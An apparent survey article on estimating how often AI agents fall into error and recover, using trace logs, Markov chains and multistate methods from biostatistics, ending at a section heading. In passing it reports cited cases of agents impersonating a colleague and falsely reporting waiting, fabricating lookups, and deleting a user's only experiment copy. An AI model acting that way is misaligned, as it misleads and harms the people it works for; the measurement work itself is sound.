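# Estimating how often AI agents make errors and recover from them, using logs of their runs

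## Agent runs as moves between being on track and being in error

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through a series of actions, such as issuing a command, calling a tool or clicking a button. It reads the result of each action before deciding what to do next. A *run* is one attempt at one task, from start to stop, and a *step* is one action within a run together with the observation that comes back. Agents make mistakes and sometimes correct them, so a run can move between being *on track* (it contains no uncorrected error) and *in error* (it contains at least one). The *onset rate* is the probability per step that a run on track falls into error, and the *recovery rate* is the probability per step that a run in error gets back on track. Logs of past runs contain much of the information needed to estimate both rates. Biostatisticians have already developed most of the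 statistical methods, to study diseases that come and go and that doctors sometimes misdiagnose.

### What a trace holds

A run's *trace* is the log of its steps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) write each step as the agent's thought, its action and the observation that the environment returned. They studied 2,518 runs, which averaged 28 steps on software repairs, 33 on terminal tasks and 10 on bioinformatics questions. The longest run had 200 steps. Command-line work leaves especially detailed traces. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) bases its process indicators on the commands, their exit codes (numbers that programs return to signal success or failure), the text of error messages, and whether the agent ran a check near the end of the run.

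A trace does not label when the agent is in error. The running example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a released log of 201 events, including 98 agent actions, over 22 minutes. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, then clone it and start a server. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", asked somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Such a run need not produce an error message, so a reader has to judge from the trace that it went wrong early and stayed wrong.

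### Why a pass rate is not enough

Most evaluations discard the trace and record only whether the run passed, which Rahman and colleagues call "a single bit". This result is a poor guide to errors in both directions. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restored the exact situation just after an agent had made a mistake of its own and let 12 models continue from there. On AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 84 of these continuations passed the task's test, but in 40 of them the original error was still there at the end, in some cases as a duplicate payment. Conversely, on a customer-service benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B with repair guidance corrected 26% of the errors but completed no recovery by the study's full standard, which also requires finishing the task and telling the user about the error.

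Passing runs also differ in how the agent reached the solution. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) sorts successful runs on 36 tasks into those where the agent anticipated the pitfall and those where it made the error and then repaired it. The second group made up 39% to 44% of the successes, depending on the training horizon. In *AgentLens* (2026), all eight models ranked differently by pass rate than by the quality of their successful runs. The quality ranking scores each model only on tasks it solved, so the comparison needs some care. GPT-4o rose from eighth by pass rate to third by quality, perhaps partly because of which tasks it solved, as *AgentLens* acknowledges.

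Some recent benchmarks report errors and recoveries separately. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) defines a success rate, a deviation rate (the fraction of steps labelled as deviations) and a recovery success rate. *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents in a video game, counts first errors over all tasks but recoveries only over cases with a first error. Of those 565 cases, 179 (31.7%) recovered within ten decisions. These measures improve on a pass rate, but they are still shares of steps or cases, and the share that recovers within ten decisions depends on the choice of ten. Rates per step avoid this problem but require a statistical model of the run.

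### Four states and an invented example

The model has four *states*, the conditions a run can occupy: on track, in error, success and failure. Success and failure are *absorbing* states, meaning that a run which enters one never leaves it. A *transition matrix* lists, for each state, the probabilities of where the run will be one step later. Here is the matrix of an invented agent, with numbers that make the arithmetic easy:

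| From | On track | In error | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| In error | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 |

Each row adds up to 1. Every run starts on track, the onset rate is 0.06, and the recovery rate is 0.20. The two zeros are simplifications: in this example, a run cannot succeed with an error outstanding or fail without one. The AppWorld result above shows that real success tests sometimes pass runs that still have an error outstanding.

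An *error spell* is the stretch of steps from an onset to recovery, or to the end of the run. At each step in error, the agent has a 0.20 chance of recovering and a 0.10 chance of failing, so its total chance of leaving that state is 0.30. A spell therefore lasts 1/0.30 = 3.3 steps on average, and two thirds of spells end in recovery.

The chance of success takes one more line. An agent leaves the on-track state with probability 0.10 per step, 0.04 to success and 0.06 to error. So 40% of on-track stretches end in success and 60% in an error, from which the agent returns two times in three and then stands exactly where it began. Writing *s* for the probability that a run on track eventually succeeds,

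$$s = 0.4 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times s = 0.4 + 0.4\,s,$$

which gives *s* = 2/3.

Now suppose the agent makes 300 runs. After any on-track stretch there is a 0.4 chance of another one (an error, then a recovery), so a run contains 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 such stretches on average and the 300 runs contain 500. Each lasts 1/0.10 = 10 steps, which makes 5,000 on-track steps. Sixty per cent of the 500 stretches end in error, giving 300 spells of 3.3 steps each, or 1,000 steps in error. In expectation, then, the traces hold these counts:

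| From | Steps | Stays | Moves to the other condition | Ends of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 5,000 | 4,500 | 300 onsets | 200 successes |
| In error | 1,000 | 700 | 200 recoveries | 100 failures |

The counts in a real batch of 300 runs would vary around these figures. The 300 onsets average one per run, but the agent makes no errors in 120 runs, and all 300 error spells occur in the other 180. Of the 200 successful runs, 80 include at least one repaired error.

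With more than two working states the hand calculation gets tedious, and matrix algebra does the same job. Let *Q* be the part of the matrix that covers moves among the non-absorbing states. Then

$$N=(I-Q)^{-1},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0.06\\0.20&0.70\end{pmatrix},\qquad N\approx\begin{pmatrix}16.7&3.3\\11.1&5.6\end{pmatrix},$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and each entry of *N* is the expected number of steps in one state, given the starting state. The top row covers runs that start on track: 16.7 steps on track and 3.3 in error, which is 5,000 and 1,000 over 300 runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies this classical result to agents, with states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying in place of the two conditions used here. So far the method has passed its tests only on synthetic traces. Wang and colleagues sketch a chain closer to this one, with clean, contaminated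 and failed states, as an illustration.

### What the two rates are for

A second invented agent has an onset rate of 0.02, a third of the first agent's, but it never recovers from an error. Like the first agent, it finishes successfully with probability 0.04 per on-track step. It therefore leaves the on-track state with probability 0.06 per step and succeeds in two thirds of its runs (0.04/0.06). The first agent has the same success rate, so pass/fail results cannot distinguish the two agents, however many runs are recorded.

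The difference matters a great deal to someone supervising the agents. Once the first agent falls into error, it has a 2/3 chance of recovering and then a 2/3 chance of succeeding, so its chance of succeeding unaided is 44%. The second agent's chance is zero, so there is no point in waiting for it to recover. Whether to wait for the first agent depends on how much effort an intervention takes. A fresh start would restore the two-thirds chance of success but would take another 20 steps on average.

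Measuring whether an intervention helps agents recover requires separate data. Dokme and colleagues tested several kinds of help on BFCL, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, and found that telling a model it had made an error, or even where the error was, had almost no effect. Guidance on how to repair the error raised the number of runs with a corrected error from 10 to 70 of 228, although only 37 of those 70 counted as complete recoveries. An agent's recovery rate therefore depends on what help it gets, if any. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) measures unaided recovery by restarting computer-use agents from states drawn from their own failures, without warning them that anything is wrong, and allowing up to 100 further steps to fix the problem.

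The rates can also be used to estimate how much an improvement would raise success. For the first invented agent, halving the onset rate to 0.03 would raise success from 67% to 80%, and doubling the recovery rate to 0.40 would raise it to 77%. (Each row must still add up to 1, so the chance of staying on track rises to 0.93 in the first case and the chance of staying in error falls to 0.50 in the second, with everything else unchanged.) Comparing real agents is more complicated because recovery depends heavily on the environment, which this arithmetic leaves out. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents solved the task in 72% of runs after a first mistake and computer-use agents in only 19%. They attribute the gap to feedback, because failing tests and error messages expose a programming mistake even when the agent overlooks it. It would therefore be a mistake to assume,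 without checking, that an agent's recovery rate in one environment applies in another.

Forecasting is the third use. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the example of a team whose refund agent passes 72% of its tests. The team wants to know how the agent would do with a larger step budget or a fallback search tool. The team can't predict either result from a single pass rate, but it can estimate both from a fitted chain if the chain describes the agent well enough.

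### The same model in medicine

The four-state picture is a variant of what biostatisticians call the *illness-death model with recovery*. *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* (Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to patients with heart failure, who are at home, in hospital or dead. Being at home corresponds to being on track, being in hospital to being in error, discharge to recovery and death to failure. The trial it analyses had 1,022 patients, 3,016 rehospitalisations and 663 deaths. The conventional analysis stops at each patient's first event and leaves out everything that happened afterwards. An analysis of agents that stops at the first mistake loses information in the same way. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2025) uses chronic obstructive pulmonary disease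 as its example, because the symptoms develop and resolve repeatedly. The patient models have one absorbing state, death, while the agent model has two, failure and success, and a run that succeeds is no longer exposed to the risk of error. Multistate methods allow several absorbing states, so this difference requires little change to the mathematics.

A more practical difference is that medical models mostly run in continuous time, because a patient can fall ill at any moment. They use *intensities* in place of per-step probabilities. An intensity is the chance of a move within a very short interval, divided by the length of the interval, so it is a rate per day or per year and can exceed 1. A constant intensity of λ gives a probability of 1 − e<sup>−λ</sup> of having left the state after one unit of time; with λ = 0.357 this is 0.30, the invented agent's chance of leaving the error state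 in one step. An agent acts once per step and the trace records every step, so per-step probabilities are simpler for agents and lose no information. Intensities become useful when wall-clock time matters, or when somebody inspects the run only at irregular moments, as with the arthritis patients in Gorfine and colleagues' review, whose joints were X-rayed roughly every two years. The same ideas apply in both versions, but an intensity can't be used directly as a per-step probability, or vice versa.

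### What the model takes for granted

All the arithmetic above uses the *Markov assumption* that the next state depends only on the present state, not on how the run got there. The invented agent has the same 0.20 chance of recovering whether it has been in error for one step or fifteen, and whether this is its first error or its fifth. This assumption seems doubtful for agents, and it is doubtful for patients too. Gorfine and colleagues note that flare-ups of lung disease may become more frequent and slower to resolve as the disease progresses. They describe *semi-Markov* models, in which the risk of leaving a state depends on the time already spent there.

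An agent can be more likely to err after an error without violating the Markov assumption. Rahman and colleagues report that in software engineering an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. A Markov chain with two states produces this kind of contrast. The invented agent, for example, is in error at the next step with probability 0.06 if it is on track now and 0.70 if it is in error now. Evidence against the assumption has to come from runs that are in the same state now but have different pasts.

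The counts in the example also require knowing the true state at every step. In practice, a labeller (a person, a program or another language model) marks the steps and sometimes gets them wrong. If the labeller wrongly marks one step as an error during an on-track stretch, the mistake looks like an onset followed immediately by a recovery, which raises both estimated rates. A *hidden Markov model* treats the true states as a chain observed only through the labels, and it estimates the chain's movements between states separately from the labeller's errors.

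Finally, some runs stop before their outcome is known. *Censoring* means knowing only that an event had not happened by a certain step, or that it happened somewhere between two steps. A step budget produces the first kind. With a limit of 40 steps, about one in eight of the invented agent's runs would still be going at the limit. Late discovery produces the second kind, as when a test fails at step 30 because of a change the agent made at some point after step 12. Censoring also affects the recovery figure of 31.7% from *GTAGym*, which may well be too low because the ten-decision window ends early if the recording does, and the 565 cases in the denominator include those without conclusive evidence either way.

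The standard corrections need censoring to be *independent*, which roughly means that being cut off carries no information about what would have happened next. Schmeller and colleagues point out that we cannot test this from the data and have to judge it from knowledge of the setting. A step budget fixed in advance plausibly meets this condition, but an operator killing runs that look hopeless does not, because those runs are the least likely to have recovered.

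## Deciding what counts as an error and a recovery

In a real trace, it is often unclear when an error starts and when it is over. The example of the invented agent, with its 300 onsets and 200 recoveries, left out this difficulty. Labellers need a labelling protocol, a set of written rules, to decide both points. Two sensible protocols can produce quite different counts from the same trace, even if every labeller applies them perfectly.

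Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, set out an unusually detailed protocol and used it to build ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 traces containing 1,403 error events. For each event, the labeller records an *onset* (the first step at which the error occurs), a *recognition* (the first step at which the agent admits the error or visibly starts fixing it) and a *recovery* (the first step at which the trace shows that the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone). In one web task, the agent selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and types "SEA" there at step 4. It notices the mistake at step 5 and reopens the airline's website at step 8, so the error lasted two steps if noticing it counts as recovery, but five if the agent must also be back on the website.

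### The size of a step

Both rates are per step, so they depend on what counts as a step. *Annotrace* (2026), a tool for labelling traces, has to handle decisions, delegations, tool calls and responses, some nested inside others. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats each message from the model as one step. A message with three tool calls would get one label under this definition, but three if each tool call counted as a step.

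Finer steps lower the error rate per step because they increase the number of steps but not the number of errors. If the invented agent's log had two entries for every step, its 300 onsets would be spread over 10,000 on-track entries, and the onset rate would be 0.03 per entry instead of 0.06. Coarser steps can hide short errors. Sixty of the agent's 300 error spells end in recovery after a single step, and any that started and ended inside one merged step would go unlabeled. Rates from two sets of traces are therefore comparable only if the steps are the same size.

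### Wrong actions and wrong work

A labeller can judge whether the action at a step was wrong, or whether the work as it stands after that step contains a mistake. This choice probably affects the counts more than any other.

Rahman and colleagues judge individual actions, labelling a step as an error if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong on the evidence it had at the time and that led away from every path to a solution. A later step can count as correct while the earlier mistake is still in place. In their software-engineering runs, 59.6% of the steps after a wrong step were correct. Treating that figure as a recovery rate would imply that the average error lasts less than two steps. They avoid this reading by counting a run as recovered only if it goes on to solve the task, which happened in 30.5% of runs with a first mistake across all their domains.

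Fan and colleagues come closer to judging the work by labeling every later step that depends on a mistake as incorrect until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an independent subtask. This rule suits the two-condition model much better, because in that model a run is in error for as long as it contains an uncorrected error. But the exception for independent subtasks does not fit. If an agent books the wrong hotel and then turns to the flight, the labels return to correct although the hotel is still wrong, and the counts include a recovery that never happened.

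Fan and colleagues also have a neutral label for exploration, such as following a valid link to a page that turns out to be missing. Neutral steps made up 2.6% to 10.2% of all steps, depending on the benchmark and whether the run succeeded. Counting them as errors would add many error onsets, most of them probably followed by quick recoveries. It makes more sense to treat them as on track, since a failed search normally leaves no mistake in the work.

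The rule that an error must be wrong on the evidence available at the time is fair to the agent, but it can leave the labeller with a recovery that has no onset. Suppose an agent follows out-of-date instructions, breaks a configuration file and then repairs it. The repair is a recovery, but under this rule breaking the file was not an error. A protocol for evaluating the work should count the damage as an onset, whoever is to blame.

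### Overlapping errors and relapses

An agent can make a second mistake before it has fixed the first. Duan and colleagues record each mistake as a separate event, so if the agent fixes both, there are two onsets and two recoveries. In the two-condition model, the same mistakes form a single error spell, from the first mistake to the last repair. If the agent fixes only one of them, the event count includes one recovery even though the run remains in error.

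ReInBench gives some reason to prefer the single spell. Among 727 traces with errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Fixing only some of the errors seems to have done little to help agents complete the task. This evidence is weak because a trace with partial recovery must contain at least two errors and may come from a harder task.

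The labeller also has to separate new mistakes from the consequences of old ones. *CUADebug* (2026), which covers computer-use agents, briefs its annotators on this distinction. It is hard to make consistently. When Rahman and colleagues had two language models sort mistakes into original faults and consequences, Cohen's kappa was only 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Such disagreements change the number of errors counted, but they don't affect a single spell of error while the original mistake is unresolved, because the run is in error either way.

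Experimenters can remove the overlap altogether. In *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026; also titled *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*), experts repaired unrelated earlier mistakes before another agent took over a failed run, so each agent inherited exactly one original error. This makes the test cleaner but excludes runs in which an agent has to fix several problems at once.

Labellers also have to decide whether an error that comes back is a new error. Duan and colleagues start a new event if an error recurs after a verified recovery, and they keep repeated failed attempts at a repair within the old event. Merging a relapse into the original event would remove one recovery and one onset, and would count the on-track steps in between as steps in error. Wang and colleagues describe agents that got stuck in a loop, made a new plan, and changed their next action but not the belief behind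 the loop. The loop then returned in another form. A labeller who looked only at the actions, without verifying the recovery, would record a recovery and a relapse where there was one long error.

### When a recovery is complete

Duan and colleagues count any repair that works as a recovery, whether the agent undoes the mistake or finds another valid route. The agent does not have to notice its error, and 172 of the 725 recoveries in ReInBench have no recognition point. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for several steps and then choose the right product.

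An agent that notices an error may not fix it right away, or at all. Among the desktop errors that agents both recognised and eventually fixed, about a quarter took more than two further steps to fix. In 19 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent acknowledged evidence of its error but carried on unchanged.

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies a much stricter test. It pushes a computer-use agent off course and checks whether the agent gets back to an earlier state. The screen must match, and replaying the original run's remaining actions must still complete the task, because a hidden file may have changed even if the screen looks the same. One agent, EvoCUA-32B, had an average recovery rate below 1%. This is compatible with ReInBench, where agents recovered from about half of their errors, because Duan and colleagues also count reaching the goal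 by a different route as recovery. Their looser standard is enough for predicting task success, but the stricter one is better when side effects matter, for instance if the agent works on somebody's only copy of a document.

A stricter standard for recovery results in fewer recoveries and longer error spells. It can also produce transitions directly from the "in error" state to success, which the invented example doesn't allow.

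### Errors beyond repair

Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. No later step could recover the data. A protocol can count such a run as in error until it stops, or add a separate *unrecoverable* state. Wang and colleagues' illustrative chain takes the second approach, with irreversible failure as its absorbing state.

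The choice changes the denominator of the recovery rate. Suppose each of the invented agent's 100 failures becomes unavoidable at the step where the example records it, but the agent keeps working for another ten steps. Counting these 1,000 extra steps as ordinary steps in error would halve the estimated recovery rate, from 200/1,000 to 200/2,000, even though the agent would be no worse at fixing the errors it can fix.

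The drawback is that labellers have to know which errors can't be repaired. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" and waited 81 turns for a reply never recovered, but it belongs in the ordinary error state because it could have contacted the right colleague at any time. The separate state for unrecoverable errors should cover only cases where the trace shows that no further action could have helped. Runs must also be able to move directly from that state to success, because the run that destroyed the experiment passed its test.

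### Errors labelled because the run failed

Many datasets record only the error that caused a run to fail, under names such as "decisive", "critical" or "root-cause" error. Hu and colleagues define the root cause of a failed run as the earliest action that the agent does not undo and without which it could still have solved the task. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators work backwards from the failed test to the earliest decision that started the chain of problems. In runs that pass, they look for unproductive steps, such as redundant ones. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels the steps that contributed to failure, in failed runs only, using the verdicts on the final result as a guide.

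These labels are useful for debugging, but they cannot be used to estimate a recovery rate. An error qualifies only if it caused the run to fail, which excludes every error the agent repaired, so the number of recoveries is always zero.

Counting only decisive errors can be misleading, as the invented agent shows. Only 100 of its 300 errors ended in failure and count as decisive. The 200 errors it repaired are left out, and the 667 steps it spent in them count as on-track steps. The estimated onset rate falls to 100/5,667, or about 0.018, and the estimated recovery rate is zero. These estimates are almost the same as those for the second invented agent, which rarely errs and never recovers.

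Labelling every error, but only in failed runs, is better but still biased. The invented agent's 100 failed runs are expected to contain 1,667 on-track steps, 167 onsets, 556 steps in error and 67 recoveries. These counts give an onset rate of 0.10 and a recovery rate of 0.12, compared with true values of 0.06 and 0.20. The calculation assumes perfect labels, so the bias comes entirely from choosing runs by their outcome.

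Knowing the outcome can also affect the labels. A labeller who knows that a run failed has a reason to look for mistakes, and one who knows that it passed may overlook a mistake that the agent repaired. Fan and colleagues found that 31.9% to 64.6% of steps in unsuccessful runs were incorrect, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3.8% to 14.0% in successful runs. Much of this gap is surely real, but we can't tell how much is due to hindsight, because the annotators could consult official solutions and could therefore often tell how a run had turned out.

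Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, a public collection of failed question-answering runs in which people have marked a decisive step. A fresh instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, labelled each trace using a protocol with 38 fields, including where the error entered, whether the trace contained evidence against it, whether anyone flagged it, and what the agents did in response. For each run, Claude picked one main error, the earliest whose consequences reached the final failure. It had to cite a place in the trace for every step it named, but the study gives no figure for agreement between human labellers using the protocol.

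In the Who&When runs, the main error occurred a median of 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the main errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as claiming a lookup that never took place. In 68 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but only four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it.

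That result shows that replanning is often not enough to fix an error, but it doesn't show how often agents fix their errors, so it shouldn't be read as a recovery rate of 0 out of 34. If a response had completely removed an error, that error could hardly have gone on to cause the failure. The labeller would have picked another error, or the run would have succeeded.

The comparison with the human labels supports this caution. The main error that Wang and colleagues identified was at the same step as the error people had labelled decisive in 40 of the 88 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. The human label was meant for the error that caused the failure, but in most of those 11 runs it marked a genuine error that the agents went on to repair, and a different error caused the failure.

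Some failures have little to do with the agent. In 26 of the 58 hand-built Who&When runs, the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop) then submitted an answer that no agent had written. These runs are better treated as cut off by something outside the agent, because counting them as moves from error to failure would blame the agent for the crash.

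To estimate recovery, labellers need passing runs as well as failing ones, and they should not see the final score. They can read each trace in order and mark where each error begins before reading further. This reduces hindsight bias but doesn't eliminate it, because labellers have to read later steps to see whether a repair worked, and the last few steps may reveal the outcome.

### What the recovered share in ReInBench measures

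ReInBench avoids the worst of these problems because it covers passing and failing runs and records errors that agents repaired. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 produced 986 traces on OSWorld, a set of desktop and browser tasks. An agent using GPT-5 produced another 273 on a second benchmark, made up of web tasks. Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled the traces independently. Three researchers then checked every label. When the models disagreed, the researchers went through the whole trace again until they reached a consensus. They could see the models' labels and explanations, which may have influenced their decisions.

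Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors on OSWorld (54.8%) and from 66 of 201 on the web tasks (32.8%). The median recovery took two steps on OSWorld and three on the web tasks, and the longest took 78 and 48. The two percentages are hard to compare because the models and scaffolds differ. The web traces also have no screenshots, so the reviewers may have been unable to confirm some real recoveries.

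Recovery rates also differ among the OSWorld models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. On tasks where all three made errors, the rates were 64.4%, 52.7% and 43.8%, respectively. Kimi's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet shrinks from 15 percentage points to 9 in this fairer comparison, so part of the original gap came from the mix of tasks.

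None of these figures is a rate per step. The two quantities have the same numerator but different denominators:

$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{\text{recoveries}}{\text{error events}},\qquad \text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{recoveries}}{\text{steps in error}}.$$

The invented agent recovers from 200/300 = 67% of its errors, and its chance of recovering at each step in error is 200/1,000 = 0.20. An agent with a 0.02 chance of recovering and a 0.01 chance of failing at each step in error would also recover from 67% of its errors, but its average error would last 33 steps instead of 3.3. Duan and colleagues report how long the successful recoveries took but not how long the other errors lasted, so the published figures don't give the total number of steps in error needed to calculate the per-step chance.

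The median is not enough either. The invented agent's median error spell is two steps, the same as in ReInBench, but the chance that one of its spells lasts 78 steps or more is about one in a trillion. A constant recovery rate that fits the typical recovery in ReInBench therefore cannot account for the longest ones. Some errors may be much harder to repair than others, or the chance of recovery may fall the longer an error lasts.

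"Not recovered" means only that the agent had not recovered before the trace ended. Suppose the invented agent makes an error with two steps left in its budget. It has a 34% chance of recovering in time (0.20 + 0.70 × 0.20), compared with 67% if it could continue. If the budget runs out with the error unrepaired, the outcome is censored, because we don't know whether the agent would have recovered with more steps. If the agent instead declares the task finished with the error in place, we know the run has failed. ReInBench gives both cases the same label.

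Duan and colleagues also examined 613 pairs of errors in which an agent had recovered from the earlier error before the later one began. Agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors when they were of the same type as the earlier one and from 47.5% when they were of a different type. They suggest that the agents reused what they had learned. The difference could also reflect how the pairs were selected. Every pair starts with an error that the agent was able to fix, so a later error of the same type is likely to be fixable as well. An agent that repeatedly makes and corrects the same slip also contributes many pairs. The result also depends on the protocol's rule on relapses, without which recurrences would not count as new events.

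### One trace under two protocols

In an invented example, an agent has to complete an expense form with a hotel bill, a train fare and a taxi fare, all in euros. The form saves automatically, and the run ends in success when every entry is right. One labeller marks a step as in error if its action was wrong, while another marks it as in error if the form contains any mistake after the action.

| Step | Action | Wrong action? | Mistake on the form? |
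|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the form | No | No |
| 2 | Enters the hotel bill in dollars | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Opens the train receipt | No | Yes |
| 4 | Enters the train fare with the wrong date | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Opens the summary and sees two warnings | No | Yes |
| 6 | Corrects the date | No | Yes |
| 7 | Changes the hotel bill to euros | No | No |
| 8 | Enters the taxi fare | No | No |
| 9 | Reloads an old draft of the hotel entry, in dollars | Yes | Yes |
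| 10 | Changes the hotel bill to euros again | No | No |

Both labellers have followed their instructions correctly, but their counts differ:

| Count | Wrong action | Mistake on the form |
|---|---|---|
| On-track steps | 7 | 4 |
| Onsets | 3 | 2 |
| Steps in error | 3 | 6 |
| Recoveries | 3 | 2 |
| Recoveries per step in error | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Under the wrong-action labels, the agent appears to recover at once every time, although the hotel bill stayed wrong for five steps. The other labels merge the two overlapping mistakes into one spell of error and count the relapse at step 9 as a new spell. If the second labeller counted the relapse as part of the original error, steps 7 and 8 would also be in error, and there would be one recovery in eight steps, or 0.13 per step. A labeller looking for a decisive error would record none, because the run succeeded.

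## Turning labelled steps into rates

Once a labeller has marked every step as on track or in error, estimating the error and recovery rates is mostly counting and dividing. We assume for now that the labels are correct and that every run continued until it succeeded or failed. It is harder to work out how precise the estimates are and what would count as evidence that they are right.

### From counts to rates

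A Markov chain gives every possible run a probability. If the invented agent stays on track for one step, falls into error, recovers and then succeeds, that run has probability 0.90 × 0.06 × 0.20 × 0.04. The *likelihood* of a batch of runs is the product of their probabilities, and the *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the set of transition probabilities that makes this product as large as possible. The order of the moves doesn't affect the product, so only the counts matter. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the probabilities of staying on track, falling into error and succeeding. The moves out of the on-track state in the 300 runs then contribute

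$$a^{4500}\,b^{300}\,c^{200},\qquad a+b+c=1.$$

Shifting a tiny amount of probability ε from *a* to *b* changes the logarithm of this product by ε(300/*b* − 4500/*a*). At the maximum no such shift can help, so 4500/*a* = 300/*b* = 200/*c*. The probabilities are therefore proportional to the counts, and because they add up to 1,

$$\text{onset rate}=\frac{300}{5000}=0.06,\qquad \text{recovery rate}=\frac{200}{1000}=0.20,$$

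where the second figure comes from the same argument applied to the steps in error. *Matrix asymptotic calculus for plug-in maximum likelihood estimators in finite Markov chains* (2026) traces this estimator back to Anderson and Goodman in 1957 and Billingsley in 1961. Anything computed from the estimated matrix, such as the chance of eventual success, is also a maximum-likelihood estimate.

*Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains* (2025) extends the result to chains in which each move also depends on an action, even if the choice of action depends on everything that happened before. For example, an operator may read the trace so far and decide whether to give the agent repair guidance. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the recovery rate is still recoveries divided by steps in error, calculated separately for steps with and without guidance. But the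 model has to be right. If the operator saves the guidance for the hardest errors, the comparison will make guidance look worse than it is.

A recovered share can't replace these counts. The 31.7% in *GTAGym*, for example, could result from a recovery rate of 0.037 per decision with no failures, or from a recovery rate of 0.20 per decision with a failure rate of 0.43. In the first case, most of the remaining runs are still in error after ten decisions, while in the second, nearly all of them have failed.

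An agent that made no errors has no steps in error, so its recovery rate is 0/0, which is better reported as unknown than as zero. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Markov Chains* (2009) sets the probabilities of leaving an unvisited state to zero by convention, but doing so here would make an agent that never needed to recover look like one that can't.

### How many errors a precise estimate needs

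If the Markov assumption holds, each step in a state is an independent draw with the same probabilities. A rate *p* estimated from *n* steps then has a standard error of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side:

| Rate | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 300/5,000 = 0.06 | 0.0034 | 0.053 to 0.067 |
| Recovery | 200/1,000 = 0.20 | 0.0126 | 0.175 to 0.225 |

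This formula relies on large samples. *Robust Parametric Inference for Finite Markov Chains* (2020) explains that the theory works either as a single sequence gets longer or as the number of separate sequences grows. Only the second case applies to agent runs, because they end, so ten very long runs can't replace several hundred ordinary ones.

The recovery rate is the harder of the two to estimate because the agent spends only a sixth of its steps in error. Let *r* be the recovery rate and *f* the chance of failing at each step in error. Then *K* error spells contain *K*/(*r* + *f*) steps on average, and an interval of ±*h* requires

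$$K\approx\frac{3.84\;r(1-r)(r+f)}{h^2}$$

spells. For the invented agent, ±0.05 takes about 74 spells, ±0.025 takes 295 and ±0.01 takes 1,844. It averages one error spell per run, so it needs about as many runs. An otherwise similar agent that averaged one spell in ten runs would need ten times as many.

Longer spells in error add little precision to the estimated recovery rate. An agent with a recovery rate of 0.02 and a failure rate of 0.01 would produce 10,000 steps in error, ten times as many as the invented agent, from 300 spells. Yet the standard error of its estimated recovery rate would be 7% of the rate, against 6% for the invented agent. The relative error is √((1 − *r*)/recoveries), so it depends mainly on the number of recoveries, which is 200 in both cases. By this formula, the 66 recoveries that Duan and colleagues recorded on web tasks would determine a low per-step rate only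 to within about a quarter of its value, even if the number of steps in error were known.

### Moves that never occur in the data

Suppose a small batch of runs contains 30 steps in error and no recoveries. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the recovery rate is zero and so is its standard error, which is absurd from only 30 steps. Resampling the data doesn't help, since every resample also has no recoveries. *Empirical Models of Transitions between Coral Reef States* addresses this problem in ecological data with a *Dirichlet prior*, a probability distribution over the possible rows of the transition matrix. In practice, this adds a small number to every count before dividing. *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* calls these additions "fake counts".

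With one fake count for each of the four destinations, the estimated recovery rate is (0 + 1)/(30 + 4) = 0.03, with a 95% *credible interval* from 0.001 to 0.11. This means that, given the prior and the data, the rate lies in that range with 95% probability. The interval is wide because 30 steps provide little information, and the point estimate depends heavily on the prior. Adding half a count to each destination instead, which *Predictive Bayesian selection of multistep Markov chains* mentions as another common choice, would give 0.016. With the full 1,000 steps, the choice hardly matters, and adding one fake count per destination moves the estimate only from 0.2000 to 0.2002.

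Smoothing also gives positive probability to moves that the model may rule out. The invented agent can't go straight from error to success, but with one fake count, the estimated probability of that move would be about 1 in 1,000 for each step in error. Rare moves should therefore get a fake count, but moves that the protocol makes impossible should not.

### Resampling runs and tasks

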